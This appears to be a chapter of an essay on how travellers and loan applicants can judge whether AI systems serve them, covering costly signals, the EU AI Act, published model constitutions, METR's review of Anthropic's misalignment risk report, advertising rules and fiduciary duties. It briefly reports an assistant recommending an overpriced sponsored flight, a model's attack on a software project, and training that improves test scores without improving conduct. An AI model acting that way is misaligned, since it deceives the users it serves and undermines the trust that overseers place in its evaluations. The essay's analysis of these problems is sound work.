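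Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for impartial rankings is worth £1 million a year to a travel firm. A handsome set of published principles costs £50,000 whether or not the firm sells placement, so both kinds of firm will publish one. An audit that compares the rankings with the airlines' payments costs an honest firm £200,000. A firm that makes £2 million from placement would have to pay for the audit and give up that income as well, £2.2 million in all, so it would rather go without the reputation. A signal separates the two kinds of firm if

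cost to an honest firm < value of being believed < cost to a dishonest firm.

The audit meets this condition only if the auditor is hard to fool. As Liao and Sundar acknowledge, expensive signals can also shut out small companies, which may be honest.

Most cues are also meant for the people who use the system. The loan applicant never sees the credit model's interface or documentation, so a lender has little reason to design cues for him.

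### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues, who all worked for Google when they wrote their paper on assistants, propose giving users evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices as an organisation, and governance by third parties.

| Level | Possible evidence | How a dishonest firm could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tests of whether the ranking changes when an airline pays | Switch off paid placement during the tests |
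| Organisational practice | A published rule against paid ranking, and an internal team to enforce it | Publish the rule and ignore the team |
| Third-party governance | An auditor who compares the rankings with the airline contracts | Hide a contract, or hire a lenient auditor |

Manzini and colleagues think no single level is sufficient. Design is not enough on its own because large models can behave in ways their developers did not predict, and nobody can foresee every use before release. An assistant also collects a great deal of personal information, and users depend on the company's conduct to know it won't use that information against them.

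At the second level, a company can publish its principles, set up internal review bodies and monitor its products after release. The useful statements are those precise enough to be proved false. Anyone who obtains the contracts and the ranking data can check the claim "No payment from an airline affects our ranking", whereas "We care about our travellers" is too vague to test. Manzini and colleagues think good enough documentation can sometimes largely replace trust in the developer. But they also cite the complaint that companies improve their reputation as soon as they make a commitment and often suffer little if they break it. By the test above, a commitment alone is therefore a poor signal.

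Outside governance is meant to fix this, through auditors, professional bodies, regulators and laws that let people seek redress. It is also the only level that offers the applicant much. He has no reason to read a vendor's ethical charter, but a regulator can demand the lender's files. However, several companies may share responsibility. The developer of the underlying model can't anticipate every product built on it, and the company that builds the product may be unable to examine the model. Manzini and colleagues therefore treat even good documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof.

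### Intended purpose in European law

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, requires companies to state a system's purpose in writing. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A vendor that sells a credit model is a provider, and a lender that uses the model is a "deployer". A travel firm that builds an assistant on another company's model would normally be the assistant's provider.

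The declaration helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, which brings extra obligations. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers assess this themselves, supervised by national authorities.

"Intended purpose" describes a use, but not whose interests the use serves. "Assessing the creditworthiness of applicants" is a complete and truthful purpose both for a model that treats applicants fairly and for one tuned to find people who will accept a needlessly high rate. The act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a model could perform excellently in this sense and still serve the applicant badly.

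CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept of intended purpose to EU product safety law. The concept suits a lift or a pacemaker, whose maker knows what customers will do with it. It fits much less well with general-purpose systems, which the AI Act defines by their capability to serve a variety of purposes. For example, the same chatbot can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants.

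Lawyers disagree about who sets the purpose of such a system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the user does, because the user decides on the specific use. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which refers to the provider's intention. The Commission's draft also gives more responsibility to the provider. Under the draft, if a company presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The two views overlap when a business changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, because that business can then take on a provider's obligations.

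Under the draft guidelines, which are not binding, a company cannot escape the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples and advertising promote them. This rule is sensible because a company that secretly wants customers for a high-risk use can easily add an exclusion to its terms, but it would lose those customers if it left the use out of every sales presentation.

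The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, which include credit assessment, employment and education. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, shows that only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had come out by then.

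When the rules do apply, the law will offer the applicant more than it offers the traveller. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act, explains that anyone who uses a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness must first assess its impact on fundamental rights. The lender writes this assessment itself and could do it carelessly. But a regulator can later compare the assessment with the lender's decisions and emails, so writing a false one is riskier than saying nothing. Many applicants may still be left out, because the European Commission notes that the act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that leaves its old model alone might therefore avoid the rules.

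Booking a holiday is probably not a high-risk use under the act, so the rules that apply are mainly those on transparency for chatbots. These are meant to ensure that the traveller knows she is talking to a machine, which she probably knew already. They do not tell her who is paying for the top place.

### Published statements of how a model should behave

Some developers go further than the law requires and describe the character they want a model to have. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Readers can learn more about a developer's purpose from such a document than from a list of permitted uses, and critics can compare the model's conduct with it.

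A developer can easily publish such a document without meaning it. Even if the document is sincere, training may not produce the behaviour it describes, and an operator's instructions may change that behaviour.

Anthropic's own researchers have reported mixed results on the first gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. When the researchers instead trained directly on cases like those in the test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not.

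This is a reason to have more confidence in constitutions and less in test scores. A developer could honestly report an excellent score even if the training that produced it had not improved the model's conduct elsewhere. An outsider would need to know what the training cases looked like to tell whether it had.

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. He reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over, while Lindsey describes what often happens. His remark is fairly credible by the standard used here, since a company gains little by inventing a weakness in its own product. The constitution is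 therefore good evidence of what Anthropic wants, but much weaker evidence of what Claude will do in a situation unlike its training. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from what Anthropic wants.

The second gap matters more to the traveller. Qiu and Mei record Anthropic's promise that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses and that Claude will not include product placements nobody asked for. They list this as a commitment about Claude's own conversations with users, and they distinguish products of this kind from the underlying models. A travel firm that builds an assistant on Claude writes its own instructions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recommended the overpriced sponsored flight under such instructions. A traveller who had read only Anthropic's promise would not have expected that recommendation.

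A constitution is of little use to the loan applicant, because a credit model that returns a number has no character to describe. He would need the lender to state how it uses the scores.

### An outside review of a developer's claims

Developers also publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, and sometimes let outsiders review these assessments. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an assessment in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

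In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with that conclusion as a best guess. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities are a reason to expect no catastrophe for now, but they are hardly evidence that the models have good aims, and this reason for reassurance weakens with each more capable model.

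METR also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

To fake a favourable review, a company would have to find a compliant reviewer or hide the damaging evidence from an honest one. METR's published criticisms make it unlikely that the reviewer was compliant here. Hidden evidence is harder to rule out in any review, because reviewers usually depend on the company for access. Manzini and colleagues accept that developers may have legitimate safety reasons to withhold information. But the public then has to trust the reviewer's judgement of material it can't see, which is a good reason to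 want more than one reviewer.

The review was about catastrophic harm, which could affect anyone, so it is as useful to people who have never used Claude as to those who have. It doesn't help with smaller conflicts of interest, because a model that poses no risk of catastrophe can still recommend the wrong flight every day.

### Rules on advertising

Disclosure rules are meant to ensure that the traveller learns of a conflict of interest at the moment it affects her. They work best when the advertisement is a separate item that can be labelled. Qiu and Mei distinguish four ways a sponsor might influence a generative system, each harder to label than the one before.

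| Form of influence | Example | What a label could attach to |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a product | The assistant names a sponsor's hotel | The name of the hotel |
| Framing the subject | Someone asks about tiredness, and a supplement maker has paid for an answer that stresses vitamins | No particular sentence |
| Steering the next step | An agent searches one booking site and never opens its rival | A choice the user does not see |
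| Shaping preferences over time | An assistant favours one brand across months of conversations | No single conversation |

In the second case, every sentence about vitamins may be true, but the sponsor benefits because the assistant left out the advice about sleep. In the third, the rival site's hotels are missing, whereas an ordinary search page would have shown them lower down. Qiu and Mei doubt that existing rules, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines and the EU's Digital Services Act, cover influence that builds up gradually.

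Labels have problems even where they fit. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels made no reliable difference to what people chose. Honest labelling can also put a seller at a disadvantage. Qiu and Mei cite research in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed, so a seller would do better to pay for something that looks like an endorsement. A label is also easy to leave out, and a regulator would need the payment records to discover the omission.

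Qiu and Mei's comparison of answers with and without sponsorship does not depend on labels. But a company could cheat by choosing a convenient unsponsored answer as the baseline, and Qiu and Mei admit that there is no settled definition of a neutral one. They also point out that commercial influence is not always harmful, since a sponsored suggestion may be just what the user needed. A rule against all influence would therefore also block some good advice.

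None of this helps the applicant, who doesn't see the advertisement. If a vendor paid the lender to prefer its credit model, at best the loan officer would see a label.

### A duty of loyalty

Schneier wants the law to address the conflict of interest behind assistants that act as double agents. Doctors, lawyers and accountants need unusual access to their clients' affairs, so the law makes them *fiduciaries*, who must act in their clients' best interests. An assistant can have similar access to its user's moods, plans and finances, so Schneier proposes that the company controlling it should owe the user the same duty.

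*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) considers how a duty to disclose conflicts of interest would apply to chatbots, which currently have no such duty. A company that takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asks its chatbot about business loans. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, might have to warn users that it is unlikely to be neutral about Musk. An assistant would have to disclose a conflict whenever a reasonable person would think it compromised, and in serious cases it should decline to answer.

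Erickson considers three objections to a duty of loyalty for AI assistants. The first is that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty. His best reply is that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, which avoids the dispute about whether machines can be trusted. The second is that the duty would be impractical or hold back the industry. He answers that law firms and medical practices already operate under one. The comparison is a little weak, because a doctor sees one patient at a time and can explain each decision, whereas a company may be unable to explain why its model recommended a particular hotel. The third is that a loyal assistant might become overbearing, for instance by refusing to compare vapes for an adult who wants one. Erickson would have the assistant warn the user and then help, but he concedes that it will be hard to draw the line between harms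 to prevent and risks to allow.

The duty as Erickson describes it also has a weakness. It forbids a fiduciary to profit at the client's expense *without the client's consent*, and companies are good at obtaining consent. If a sentence in the terms of service counted as consent, the travel firm could carry on as before. To prevent this, the law would have to require that the traveller knew they were consenting.

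A duty also deters a firm only if the firm risks being caught. If a court would order the firm that makes £2 million from placement to pay £10 million, breaking the duty is still profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 20%. Travellers are unlikely to catch the firm that often by themselves, since few people in the experiments noticed a sponsor, so enforcing the duty requires auditors or regulators who can inspect the contracts.

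A duty of loyalty to users could make things worse for the applicant, because a credit model that was perfectly loyal to the lender would have no reason to give him the benefit of the doubt. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) bases the duty on the interests of the people a system serves, and presents it as a remedy for the incomplete consent of people whose data the system uses. That second group might include the applicant. But a lender that owed him full loyalty could hardly charge him interest, so narrower duties, such as treating him fairly and giving a reason for refusal, seem more realistic.

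### Publicly built models

Schneier also proposes public models, which he defines as models that universities, non-profit groups or governments build for the public, that individuals can run for themselves, and that are politically accountable. This definition excludes companies' free chatbots and commercial models whose parameters anyone can download. He sees public models as a counterbalance to corporate models, which he does not expect them to replace.

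A public model would have no shareholders to profit from kickbacks, an advantage that a company would find hard to imitate. But governments have their own purposes, and Manzini and colleagues list national interests among the incentives that can conflict with users'. A traveller might reasonably prefer an assistant that favours an airline to one that reports her destinations to a ministry. Public ownership also doesn't stop unwanted aims from arising in training, although open training records would make them easier to investigate.

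Schneier complains that lawmakers, including those in the EU, regulate AI systems when they should regulate the people behind them. This criticism is only partly fair to the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk but puts its obligations on the companies that provide and deploy them. Schneier admits that governments have had trouble regulating ordinary corporations, and he offers no evidence that they will do better with AI.

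Political accountability has one advantage for the loan applicant, who can vote even though he isn't a customer. However, Schneier wants anyone to be able to build on a public model, so a lender could still choose which scores lead to a refusal, and a travel firm could still add a sentence about its preferred airlines to the assistant's instructions.
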